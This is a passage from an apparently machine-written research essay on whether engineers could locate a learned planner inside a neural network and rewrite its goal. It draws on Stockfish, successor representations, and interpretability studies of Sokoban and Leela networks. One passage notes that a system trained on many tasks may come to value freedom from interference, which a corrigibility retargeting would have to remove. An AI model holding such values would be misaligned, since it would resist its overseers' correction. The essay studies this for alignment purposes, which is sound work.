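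Another critic applied the compression argument to the objective itself. A search saves space by generating a plan for each situation instead of storing them all. By the same reasoning, a network could save space by generating a goal for each situation instead of holding a single objective. A person who wants to checkmate an opponent at chess and to score at football may have no stored goal that covers both. Defenders of a single objective answered that winning covers both and takes a different form in each game. The critic replied that a process for producing goals differs from a goal, as a planner differs from a plan.

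A network like this would have a planner with a goal input but no single place that holds the overall goal. Wentworth's reply to Shah did not resolve this difficulty. Engineers would have to disconnect the process that produces goals and then find out how much of the system's competence depended on it.

Wentworth expects a general problem-solver to have stored solutions to common subproblems and rules suited to particular environments, alongside a planner. The person he was arguing with said this was roughly what they had meant by a collection of rules that different situations trigger. They still disagree about whether the collection includes a component that takes a goal as input. Wentworth argues that it does, because a large number of special-purpose rules isn't compact. That argument is convincing against a lookup table, but much less so against a modest number of rules that combine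 well.

### Whether gradient descent could reach it

So far the argument has compared finished solutions, but gradient descent has to reach one through small changes that each improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call a solution reachable if a path of roughly steady improvement leads to it. They warn that a search algorithm is complicated, and that much of it may have to be in place before it improves performance.

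A commenter under *The Plan − 2025 Update* put rough numbers on this. If a solution has 1,000 interdependent parts and does nothing useful until all of them are right, gradient descent has no signal to follow and can only find the solution by chance. The number of steps this takes grows like e^(1000c), where c is a constant that depends on the learning algorithm. If the solution comes in pieces that each help a little, the time depends mainly on the largest piece, so with pieces of at most 50 parts it grows like e^(50c). For c = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, the two expressions equal about 10⁴³ and about 150. The commenter had not worked the mathematics out properly or tested it, so the exact form may be wrong, but it is hard to dispute that gradient descent finds a solution much faster when each piece helps on its own.

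It also weakens the volume argument, which assumes that training picks at random from all the good solutions and so would probably end up in the larger region. A learner that moves step by step may never reach that region if only a narrow path leads there.

The commenter's example of an unlearnable solution is subset parity. The network receives a string of zeros and ones and must predict whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd. Even if it identifies all but one of those positions, its predictions are right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

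A planner seems easier to learn in pieces than all at once. Predicting an action's consequences is useful even without search. An agent that compares two actions and takes the better one outperforms an agent that doesn't, and looking two steps ahead improves on looking one. Recursion is harder to learn because a planner that calls itself needs ways to choose subgoals, pass them in and use the results, and none of these helps until the others work. The recursion that would make the search retargetable may therefore be the hardest part for gradient descent to find, unless training rewards its components separately.

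### Training a search into a network that no longer searches

Training can also start with a search and remove it. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study what they call internalisation, in which a system first carries out a procedure in many steps and is then trained to get the same results in far fewer.

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program was an early example of a program that learned from its own search. It scored a board with a simple formula, looked a couple of moves ahead assuming the opponent would make the best replies, and then adjusted the formula so that its immediate score matched the result of looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero (2017) did the same for Go on a much larger scale. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a tree search used this output to choose better moves. Training then pushed the network to match the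 search's choices and the final results of the games, and the improved network guided a stronger search in the next round. After enough rounds, the network alone can propose in one pass moves that once required a search.

Tsilivis and colleagues ran their own experiments on a simpler procedure, counting around a cycle. With a cycle of seven, the inputs 5, 4 and 6 give running totals of 5, 2 and 1, because the count restarts after every seven. They trained four-layer transformers, the type of network used in language models, to give the final total after 15, 20 or 25 inputs. The networks failed when trained on the final answer alone. When the training text included every running total, they learned the task and wrote the totals out one by one. The researchers then removed the written totals a few at a time as training continued. In many runs, the resulting network gave the right final answer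 immediately, with over 95% accuracy.

Researchers tested whether a network trained to stop writing out its steps still goes through them silently, one per layer. The evidence is mostly against this. The training sometimes worked in a network with a single layer, and for a fixed number of weights, wide networks did better than deep ones. The networks seem to have found shortcuts that handle many inputs in parallel, but these were less reliable than the original procedure. On sequences whose inputs added up to unusual totals, networks that wrote out their steps did almost as well as on ordinary sequences. Networks trained to skip the steps did much worse, and accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of them.

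None of these networks was planning, and counting has no goal to change, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about retargeting. They show that a correct, general, step-by-step procedure can be replaced by weights that give the same answers on familiar inputs and worse answers on others. If the same happened to a planner, the system would still appear to plan on ordinary tasks, but engineers would have no goal input to set, or at best one that worked only for the goals on which the search had originally run.

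The same paper also partly answers the learning-dynamics objection. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn subset parity if training first supplies the parity of one hidden position, then of the first two, and so on, and then removes these hints. The hints break the problem into pieces that gradient descent can find one at a time. So a model may be able to learn an algorithm that direct training cannot find if the training data spell out its steps. Human writing contains many worked-out plans, which might help a model learn to plan in a similar way, although Tsilivis and colleagues did not test that.

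### How the answer depends on the training regime

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The text's great variety is one reason this training might produce search, and Hubinger and colleagues give another. People plan, so predicting what they write may require a model of planning, and a network could use the same machinery to plan for itself. However, the network must produce each word in a single pass of fixed length, and most words require no planning. If a planner does form, its goal will vary with the text, since the network has to plan as a chess player on one page and as a swindler on another. That favours a goal input, but gives little reason for the network to have an overall goal of its own.

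Reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which a system acts for many steps and receives a score for the result, changes the pressures for and against a learned search. The system runs the network many times and can save intermediate results, which relaxes the time limit. Hubinger and colleagues expect this storage to favour search. Long tasks also contain more subproblems, which strengthens the recursion argument. But engineers often want quick answers, and penalising slow ones encourages the network to compute things in advance. The internalisation results suggest that training for a long time on the same kinds of task has the same effect. Engineers could also reduce the need for a learned search by building one into the system by hand, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues note in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument. A hand-built search would make retargeting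 much easier if the rest of the network isn't running a search of its own.

The two sides would expect different things from a trained system:

| Test | If a general search does the planning | If stored answers and rules do it |
|---|---|---|
| A goal unlike any in training | Plans remain sensible, perhaps slower | Plans get worse as the goal gets less familiar |
| Parts of the network in use | Largely the same parts for different kinds of task | Different parts for different kinds of task |
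| Progress in training | Possibly a sudden, broad jump when the search starts to work | Gradual improvement, one kind of task at a time |
| More computation per problem | Large gains on unfamiliar problems | Small gains |

Millidge's mixture would look like either general search or a set of stored answers, depending on the test. It would use stored answers for familiar goals and plan for unfamiliar ones as well as its limited search allowed. Neither tests on ordinary tasks nor good performance alone can therefore distinguish the two views. Researchers would have to try unfamiliar goals and also look inside the system to see whether the same machinery handles them.

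## Whether the search can be separated from its old goal

Even if training builds a search with a goal input, and engineers find it and write in a new goal, the system may plan badly for that goal. A fast search relies on shortcuts, and the system learned its shortcuts while pursuing the old goal. On the grid, the rule for computing h still worked after the goal moved, but the values saved for the old goal slowed the search down. A trained network might hold either kind of shortcut.

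### A chess engine with a new goal

One commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* expected the plan to fail for this reason, and gave the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own next moves, to some depth, and scores the resulting positions. It assumes each player picks the move that is best for them, and drops a line of play once it is clear that one player would avoid it. This method, called alpha-beta search, works with any way of scoring positions.

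Most of the other parts are specific to winning. The evaluation function, which scores positions, is a small neural network trained on the scores of an earlier Stockfish, and that version's scoring relied on human chess knowledge. Some rules skip moves that look unpromising. When few pieces are left, Stockfish can also consult endgame tables, which give the result and the best moves under perfect play.

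The commenter imagined retargeting Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it has at any point in a game. That goal is trivial as stated, because each player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. A better version is to have as many pawns as possible after 60 moves. The search could use that goal, but the evaluation function would still favour giving up two pawns for a winning attack. It would also favour turning a pawn into a queen, which often wins an endgame but uses up the pawn. The endgame tables would be useless, and someone would have to compute new ones.

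Bad shortcuts can make a search much slower. With about 35 legal moves in each position, there are 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, ways to play the next eight moves (four by each player). If alpha-beta search always tries the best move first, it can find the right choice after scoring about 3 million final positions. If it tries moves in random order, it needs roughly 1.8 billion, about 600 times as many. Limited to 3 million positions, the random-order search would reach only five or six moves ahead. The commenter made the same point by saying that good heuristics multiply the speed of a search.

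The commenter claimed that the best algorithm for a goal on a fixed computing budget will usually be too specialised to retarget. Equally good heuristics for the new goal may not exist, and if they do, finding them would probably take a separate learning process. The same would apply to human values, since an AI could have the right concept of them and still be bad at estimating how its actions would affect them in the long run.

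Programmers have adapted Stockfish to other goals. *Chess Variant Engines*, an online guide, describes a version called Fairy-Stockfish that plays many variants of chess, including antichess, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. So one program can search for nearly opposite goals. But users can train a separate network for each variant, and hobbyists load different ones for different variants. This supports the commenter's view that the search carries over and the evaluation has to be learned again. It isn't a clean test, because most variants change the rules, with or without changing the goal.

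### Heuristics that belong to the environment

Shah raised a similar objection about A*. He did not see how engineers could change the heuristic to suit a new goal, even if they knew exactly which goal they wanted. He also expected a more powerful search to need more specialised heuristics.

Wentworth replied that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a useful guide between almost any two places on a road map. The busy shopper's rule of finding a free slot first works just as well for planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. It would be less useful to someone with plenty of free time, whatever they were planning.

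He gives two reasons for this pattern. First, most plans in the same environment face the same constraints, such as the laws of physics, the law of the land, and limited time and money, and the same few are usually the bottleneck. A heuristic that comes from relaxing those constraints will therefore help with many goals. Second, he draws on natural abstraction, the idea that distant parts of the world affect each other mainly through a few summary quantities, so controlling those quantities is useful for many purposes. He also expects stored solutions to common subproblems to be reusable.

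Chess partly supports him. Knowing which pieces are under attack helps a player whether the goal is to win or to keep pawns, and a player who has captured most of the opponent's army can usually protect their own pawns. Another commenter argued that programs like AlphaGo owe much of their success to the choice of actions. The program picks among whole moves, a few of which can change the game, and never has to plan muscle twitches. A good set of actions would also remain useful if the goal changed.

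The pattern fails when the new goal reverses the value of something that was useful for the old one. A large army is an asset in chess but not in antichess. Corrigibility, one of Wentworth's candidate targets, may be a more serious example. Resources, influence and freedom from interference help with most goals, so a system trained on many tasks might have learned to value them. A system retargeted to accept correction would have to stop treating freedom from interference as useful, but it would keep the habits that help with most goals, including some the engineers wanted to remove.

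The pattern also fails when a heuristic summarises which actions led to success in training. Stockfish's evaluation function, for example, contains a lot of information about chess but expresses it as a prediction about winning. To recover the parts that are useful for keeping pawns, engineers would have to separate the chess knowledge from the goal of winning, and training does not particularly favour storing the two separately.

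### What survives in a three-square corridor

Reinforcement learning has a precise way to make part of this separation. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993 as the successor representation. The agent stores how much time it expects to spend in each place in future, and stores separately how much reward each place gives. To find the value of its current position, it combines the two:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

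Here V(s) is the value of being in place s, R(s′) is the reward for each step spent in place s′, and the sum runs over all places s′. M(s, s′) is the expected number of steps the agent will spend in s′ if it starts from s, with later steps counting for less. With a discount of 0.9, a step one move away counts as 0.9 and a step two moves away as 0.81.

Suppose a corridor has three squares, left, centre and right. The right square pays 1 per step, so the agent has learned always to go right. When it reaches the right square, it stays there. The stored values of M are:

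| Starting square | Time in left | Time in centre | Time in right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Centre | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the reward on the right, the squares are worth 8.1, 9 and 10. If the reward there doubles, the agent can double the one entry in R and get the correct new values at once.

Now the reward moves to the left square. Engineers update R, the equivalent of setting a new goal, and leave M alone. The centre is now worth 0 according to the stored predictions, because the old policy never goes left from there. An agent that did go left would receive 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, for a total of 9. M is still correct for an agent that always goes right, but that is no longer the best way to act.

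Keeping the goal separate from the rest of a system is not enough to make the system retargetable. M contains no rewards and seems to describe only the environment, but it depends on the policy the agent learned for the old goal. A plain map of the corridor, which records only where each move leads, would not have this problem. Wentworth's claim holds for heuristics derived from such a map, but M is also a kind of environmental knowledge, and it fails when the new goal is somewhere the old policy never goes.

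A little search can repair some of the damage. From the centre, an agent that looks one move ahead sees that the left square is worth 1 and the right square 0, so it goes left. From the right square, both options look worthless, so the agent needs to look two moves ahead. In a corridor of 100 squares, an agent at the far right would have to look 99 moves ahead to see any difference. Looking that far ahead is easy in a corridor, where there is only one way to go, but hard in a world with many choices at every step.

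The agent could also relearn M. If it updates its policy, recalculates M and repeats, it finds the correct policy for the three-square corridor in two rounds. But if it keeps its old action whenever two actions look equally good, the correct policy spreads by one square per round, so a 100-square corridor would take 99 rounds.

In 2017 André Barreto and colleagues extended the idea to successor features. The agent tracks general features of its situation instead of places, and a goal is a set of weights on those features. It keeps predictions for several policies and, for each new goal, takes the action that looks best under any of them. With exact predictions, it does at least as well on the new goal as every policy it has stored. If the agent in the corridor also knew a policy of always going left, it would value the centre at 9 straight away. The researchers also proved a limit on how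 far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy, and the limit loosens as the new goal gets further from its training goals. This suggests training on varied goals would help with retargeting, but goals unlike any in training would still be difficult.

Old values can also keep a search pursuing its old goal, not just slow it down. A* can still reach a new goal with bad estimates because it checks whether it has arrived. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead often has no such check and evaluates the position it ends in by its stored values. If engineers changed such a planner's goal but left the old values of 8.1, 9 and 10 in place, it might keep moving right, toward the old goal. The Sokoban-playing network in the next section has activations that look like stored values, so the danger is not purely hypothetical.

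### A perfect model that still stalls

Heuristics that accept any goal can fail in a different way. The simplest one is to choose whatever reduces the agent's distance to the goal. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a planner using this rule can get stuck forever, even if it predicts the result of every action perfectly and always finds the best short plan.

In their example, the agent moves along a curve whose points are (s, s²). Its goal is at s = 2, which is the point (2, 4). Each action increases s by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead, so it can advance by at most 5/8 at a time. Starting from s = −1.5, the squared straight-line distance to the goal changes like this:

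| s | −1.5 | −0.875 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 1 | 1.625 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 15.3 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The only route to the goal first moves away from it. Every five-action plan that moves the agent increases the distance, so the planner keeps choosing to stay where it is. If it aims at the next point in the table instead of the final goal, it gets there in six plans. It would also start moving if it planned 17 actions ahead, because by then the distance is lower than at the start. A* avoids the problem on the grid because it keeps a list of other squares to try, whereas a planner that moved only to squares closer to G would stop at the wall at (3,4).

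Liu and colleagues then tested the idea on four simulated control tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position. They used learned models that predict how an encoded image will change after a series of actions. The goal was an image from 100 to 150 actions later in a recorded run. The planner repeatedly sampled five-action plans and refined the best ones. When it scored plans by their distance to the final goal, it succeeded in 9.2% of attempts. The researchers then found a recording that started near the agent's position and ended near the goal, and aimed the planner at the point five actions into it. Success rose to 59.8% with the same model and search.

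Extra search did not make up for a bad target. On every task, two rounds of refinement with a nearby target did better than 30 rounds with the final goal. On the block-pushing task, the agent stalled in 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal and took a detour in all 89 successes with nearby targets.

These planners were easy to retarget in the narrow sense that they accepted any goal image without further training. But they also needed information about which intermediate steps led to the goal, and in this experiment that information came from recordings. Copying the actions from the closest recording, with no planning, succeeded 83.0% of the time from the ordinary starting positions. Using the model to choose among eight recorded options raised this only to 83.8%. Prediction helped more when the researchers disturbed the starting position, succeeding 72.3% of the time compared with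 65.6% for copying.

The difficult case for retargeting is a goal for which the system has no such experience. An AI may understand what its user intends and predict the immediate effects of its actions well, but still not know which early steps lead to the goal. Wentworth's recursive search is supposed to find those steps by setting its own subgoals. The result shows that a goal input and a good model of the world are not enough, but it is not direct evidence against his design, because these planners did not set their own subgoals.

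### Whether a weaker planner is good enough

The Stockfish commenter and another participant then argued about how much a loss of skill would matter. The reply to the chess argument began with the claim that specialised systems may be faster at their own tasks, but most of the risk will come from artificial general intelligences (AGIs). Because AGIs can handle a very wide range of tasks, they should be able to pursue a new goal too.

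The commenter answered that being general does not mean being equally good at everything. People can devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they are much better at seeking status. They also build specialised tools for tasks they do badly themselves, and an AI would probably do the same. An AI that wanted to promote human values could easily train powerful tools to maximise something measurable, but it might not know how to train one to promote those values, which would be its own version of the alignment problem.

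The other participant thought this set the standard too high, since nobody had claimed that a retargeted AI would pursue human values as well as it had pursued its old goal. They thought the objection depended on competition fierce enough that modified AIs would lose out to unmodified ones. They expected less competition, and thought that anyone with tools good enough to retarget one system could probably retarget all the relevant systems. Those systems would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough.

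The commenter replied that even moderate competition would matter because the gap could be very large, as if one side had only support vector machines, an older kind of machine learning, while the other had gradient descent. More computing power would not easily close a gap like that.

The two sides disagree about the size of the handicap and about how many systems engineers could retarget. A small handicap would be tolerable even if some systems kept their old goals, but a large one would require almost everyone to accept it at the same time, which would be difficult because any developer who refused would have the more capable system. The participant who expected less competition did not explain how developers would agree on this. The commenter did not show that the handicap would be as large for a general system as for a chess program, which trains on a single goal.

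The size of the handicap also depends on the target. If engineers changed the maze agent's goal from red things to doors, the agent would lose little, because it would still navigate the same corridors. An AI trained to carry out instructions from many different users would probably lose little if its target became what the user intends, but it would have had much less practice at promoting human values directly. Engineers therefore have another reason to prefer Wentworth's more modest targets, at least at first.

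Another commenter suggested that finding the search could be useful even if engineers could not retarget it. They could read its goal and, if it was wrong, change the training and start again. They might not have to finish each run, since the goal could settle early. The system would then learn its heuristics and the right goal together, which would avoid the handicap. But the engineers would again be relying on training to produce the goal, which gives up the main advantage of retargeting. If they kept restarting until their tools showed the goal they wanted, they might also end up with a system that has a different goal the tools fail to detect.

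## Planning found inside trained networks

Since 2024, researchers have found planning or look-ahead inside several trained networks whose designers did not build it in. Some play a puzzle game or chess, and others complete sentences and rhymes. Three questions about each network matter for retargeting: whether it searches, whether it represents its goal separately from the search, and whether anyone has changed that goal and found that the network then pursued the new one competently. The evidence for search is fairly good in one small network, and weaker in networks that are more like the systems people want to align. Evidence for a goal that engineers can change is scarce in all of them.

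### Reading a plan and showing that the network uses it

Researchers often look for a plan with a probe, a simple model that they train to predict something from a network's activations (its internal numbers for a given input). If a probe can predict a move ten steps ahead, the activations contain information about that move, but the network may not be using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's later outputs, even though the task requires no planning.

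To show that a plan drives behaviour, researchers have to edit the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, call a plan "causally represented" only if a simple model can read the future actions from the activations and changing what it reads changes the actions accordingly.

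Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box sits on a target square. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The network, called DRC(3,3), follows a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues. It has 1.29 million weights and no built-in component for simulating future positions. It learned by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes. It received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

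Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to predict, for each square, which way a box would next move from it. The probe scored 86.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, and could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations so that the probe would predict a different direction. For example, suppose an activation is (1, 0) and the probe for "up" weights its two numbers by (3, 4). The score for "up" is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The smallest change that raises the score to 30 is to add (3.24, 4.32), which gives 3 × 4.24 + 4 × 4.32 = 30. The researchers made this kind of change at a single square and set the scores for the other directions to zero.

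The box moved as intended in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the intended push would have trapped a box permanently, and the network avoided it. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

A second probe, for the player's own movements, shows why the editing step matters. It predicted the player's future path fairly well, with a score of 72.3, but editing the activations to match a different path changed the player's move in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% on the more generous count.

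Bush and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result at about the same time in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Bush and colleagues also used probes on this type of network and found a plan that affected its behaviour. The way the decoded plans developed led them to suggest that the network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. They tested edits to a key step on simple handmade levels, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues could alter any step on hard levels.

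Six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7% and made the decoded plan longer and more accurate. Sometimes the network walked in circles before making an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster during those circles than at other times.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They saw the network revise its plan, but did not find two plans represented at the same time or any place where the network scored plans. Also, the levels where extra thinking time helped most were not those where A* has to examine the most positions.

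### How the Sokoban network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the network's weights and found that the network stores its plan in a form people can read without a probe.

The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that matches the board, apart from a shift of a square or two. A high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will get pushed right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 20 that track the movements of boxes, 10 that track the player and 29 that combine several directions. The other 37 mostly mark targets or other objects, pass on the next move, or have no clear meaning.

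The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A simplified case shows how this works. Nine squares lie in a row, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 9, so the box has to move right from squares 1 to 8. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate the "box right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 8, beside the target. Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, then copy the activation one square forward from the box and one square backward from the target:

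| Round | Squares active in "box right" |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 8 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 |

After three rounds the two ends meet and the route is complete. Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that continue straight, so the network tends to plan a turn only when the straight route is blocked. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the plan from running past them. The kernels encode where a push leads and which pushes are impossible, so they contain part of a model of the game.

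The same kernels also undo bad plans. When a route runs into a wall, the activation there becomes strongly negative, and the kernels carry this negative signal back along the route, weakening the route until another can replace it. On one 20-by-20 level, the part of the plan growing backward from the target went straight on at a fork, turned, and hit a wall. The negative signal then spread back, and the plan restarted from the fork in the other direction. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

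Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this test on plan squares, taken from 512 levels, that had lost more than half their activation in one step. If backtracking depends on the negative signal, making it positive should prevent the square from being erased. It did so in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold moves far in the future, and in 48.9% for channels that hold the next ten or so moves. They attribute the lower figure to negative signals in the near-term channels also having other functions.

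One of those jobs is choosing between routes. In the near-term channels, the different directions suppress each other at every square, so a slightly stronger one soon shuts off the others, an effect Taufeeque and colleagues call winner-takes-all. In a level they built with two equally good routes, both routes appeared at first, and one disappeared within a couple of steps. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This suppression does not happen in the far-future channels, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

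### Testing the account and extending the network's reach

To test whether path channels carry the plan, the researchers erased a set of channels' memory of the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the board and the rest of its memory. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels, they also erased the memory of random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. The path channels matter more, though the network needs some of the others too.

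They also edited the channels directly, over 10,000 moves, to make the player take a different move. The scores below count an edit as a success if any alternative move worked, and include the two 2024 probes for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
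| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Player probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are expected, because those channels come just before the network's output. The path channels are more interesting because they hold the plan itself. Player path channels score lower partly because they affect the move only when the player is not pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also weighted channels that merely correlate with the plan.

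Understanding the kernels allowed the team to extend the network's planning without further training. The network had only seen 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones the activation faded as the plan grew, so that it could not extend a route beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The fading is easy to picture with made-up numbers. If each copy kept 90% of the previous square's strength, a route of 30 squares would end with about 4% of the original strength. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update the network's memory by a constant, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level that it had failed before. (A probe picked the moves, because the network's own output layers only fit the original board size.)

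The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct. A larger constant left the plan unable to backtrack and made the activations chaotic. Even with the smaller constant, the plan faded again on much larger boards.

Training produced this machinery early and fairly suddenly, with the winner-takes-all pattern appearing after about 19 million of the run's 2 billion steps. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, also developed path channels and similar plan-extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. An automatic labelling method found an average of about 27 box channels and 7 player channels per network, but these counts are rough because the method agreed only moderately with the hand labels on the original network.

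### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They point to its planning process and to the path channels, which behave somewhat like a learned estimate of how good each move is. Targets send positive signals along a route, obstacles send negative ones, and the network follows the route with the strongest signal. They also argue that this internal value differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter route connects sooner.

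They tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and selected the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network selected the shorter one. So the network follows the plan it can finish first, which usually but not always matches what the training rewarded. The test also shows that the existing contents of a network's memory can override a better option, as the old stored values could in the corridor example.

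The case for search is stronger than it was in 2024, when the team could not find competing plans. The path channels hold partial routes side by side, and a winner-takes-all mechanism picks one. This comes close to the team's earlier definition of search, but the network compares the strength of signals instead of evaluating each route's outcome, as a chess program does when it scores a position. Signal strength depends partly on how quickly a route connects and on built-in biases between directions. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain some of the network's behaviour, such as how it decides to switch between boxes or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no good reason. Calling the network a mesa-optimiser seems fair in a modest sense, because it compares plans by a standard that training never specified directly.

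The network is a weaker example of the system that Wentworth's plan needs. Each plan it forms starts from the boxes and targets on the board. The target squares vary from level to level, so in one sense the network accepts a new goal every time. But the aim of getting boxes onto targets is built into the kernels that activate a route wherever a target appears. The network has no input for a different kind of aim, such as keeping a box away from a target. Of Shah's two architectures, it resembles the one that runs a single search with one goal in its weights.

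Eight of the network's channels mostly mark targets, so an engineer might try writing a target onto an empty square in those channels to see whether the network pushes a box to that square. The interventions in the 2025 study changed moves, routes and kernel strengths, but none moved a target inside the network.

The closest evidence, from earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024, is discouraging. They trained a probe for the next target and edited the activations to match a different one. This had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% on a more generous count. When they forced the network onto a worse plan and then stopped editing, it usually found a better plan and followed it. They suspect that this kind of editing worked poorly because the edits changed only one square, while the rest of the activations still described the old plan. A retargeting edit would probably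 have to change all the places where the network represents the goal, and keep changing them while the input board still shows the original targets.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The first chess evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally uses its network to guide a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search, when it computes a move from the board position in a single pass. The network has 109 million weights and, without search, plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

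Most positions do not require look-ahead, so the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept those that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. That left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers counted each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

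The researchers used activation patching to find out which activations matter. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If Leela's choice changed a lot, the replaced activations must have held information Leela needed.

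Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each position among the other squares, excluding the one that differed between the two copies and the one where the first move lands. On average, that effect was less than a third as large on the logarithmic scale they used.

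They also found an attention head that seems to carry this information back to the present move. Attention heads move information between positions in a network, which in Leela are the squares of the board. This head often moved information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When the researchers blocked that connection, the odds of the correct move fell sharply in more than 10% of puzzles. Blocking the head's 4,095 other connections at once had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, and Leela seems to use them to compute what that piece will do after the third move. A probe could predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

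These experiments show that Leela uses information about a future move, at least in hard tactical positions. They do not show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues traced one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. This version of Leela also learned by imitating records of an earlier model's tree searches, so it is weak evidence about whether training can produce look-ahead without a search to copy. It fits better with the internalisation experiments in the section on whether training produces a search.

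Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network uses information about the fifth and seventh moves in a sequence, which are the player's own third and fourth. The signal was weaker for later moves, and the seventh seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

The mechanism also depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. The head that carried information back from the third move mattered most when the opponent replied by capturing on the square where the player had just moved, and less when all three moves went to different squares. It was also more active in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while a different head played a larger role in the others. This looks more like several specialised mechanisms than one planning routine, which would make the goal harder to isolate. But the head responded to the same pattern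 whether it occurred at moves one to three or three to five, so the network does reuse the mechanism to some extent.

To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it had no clear preference between two good first moves. Disturbing the square where one line began made Leela more likely to choose the other line, and disturbing the square of a line's third move often had the same effect. This is some evidence that the network compares the later consequences of two alternatives, though Cruz concedes that he cannot tell whether the behaviour is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Both lines were ways of winning, so the experiment moved Leela between two plans for the same goal. Neither chess study tried to make the network pursue a different goal.

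### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they can prepare for words that come later. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two forms of this planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write the preceding words so that the future word fits. Backward planning is closer to what people usually mean by planning, because the model has to work back from a goal to the steps that lead to it.

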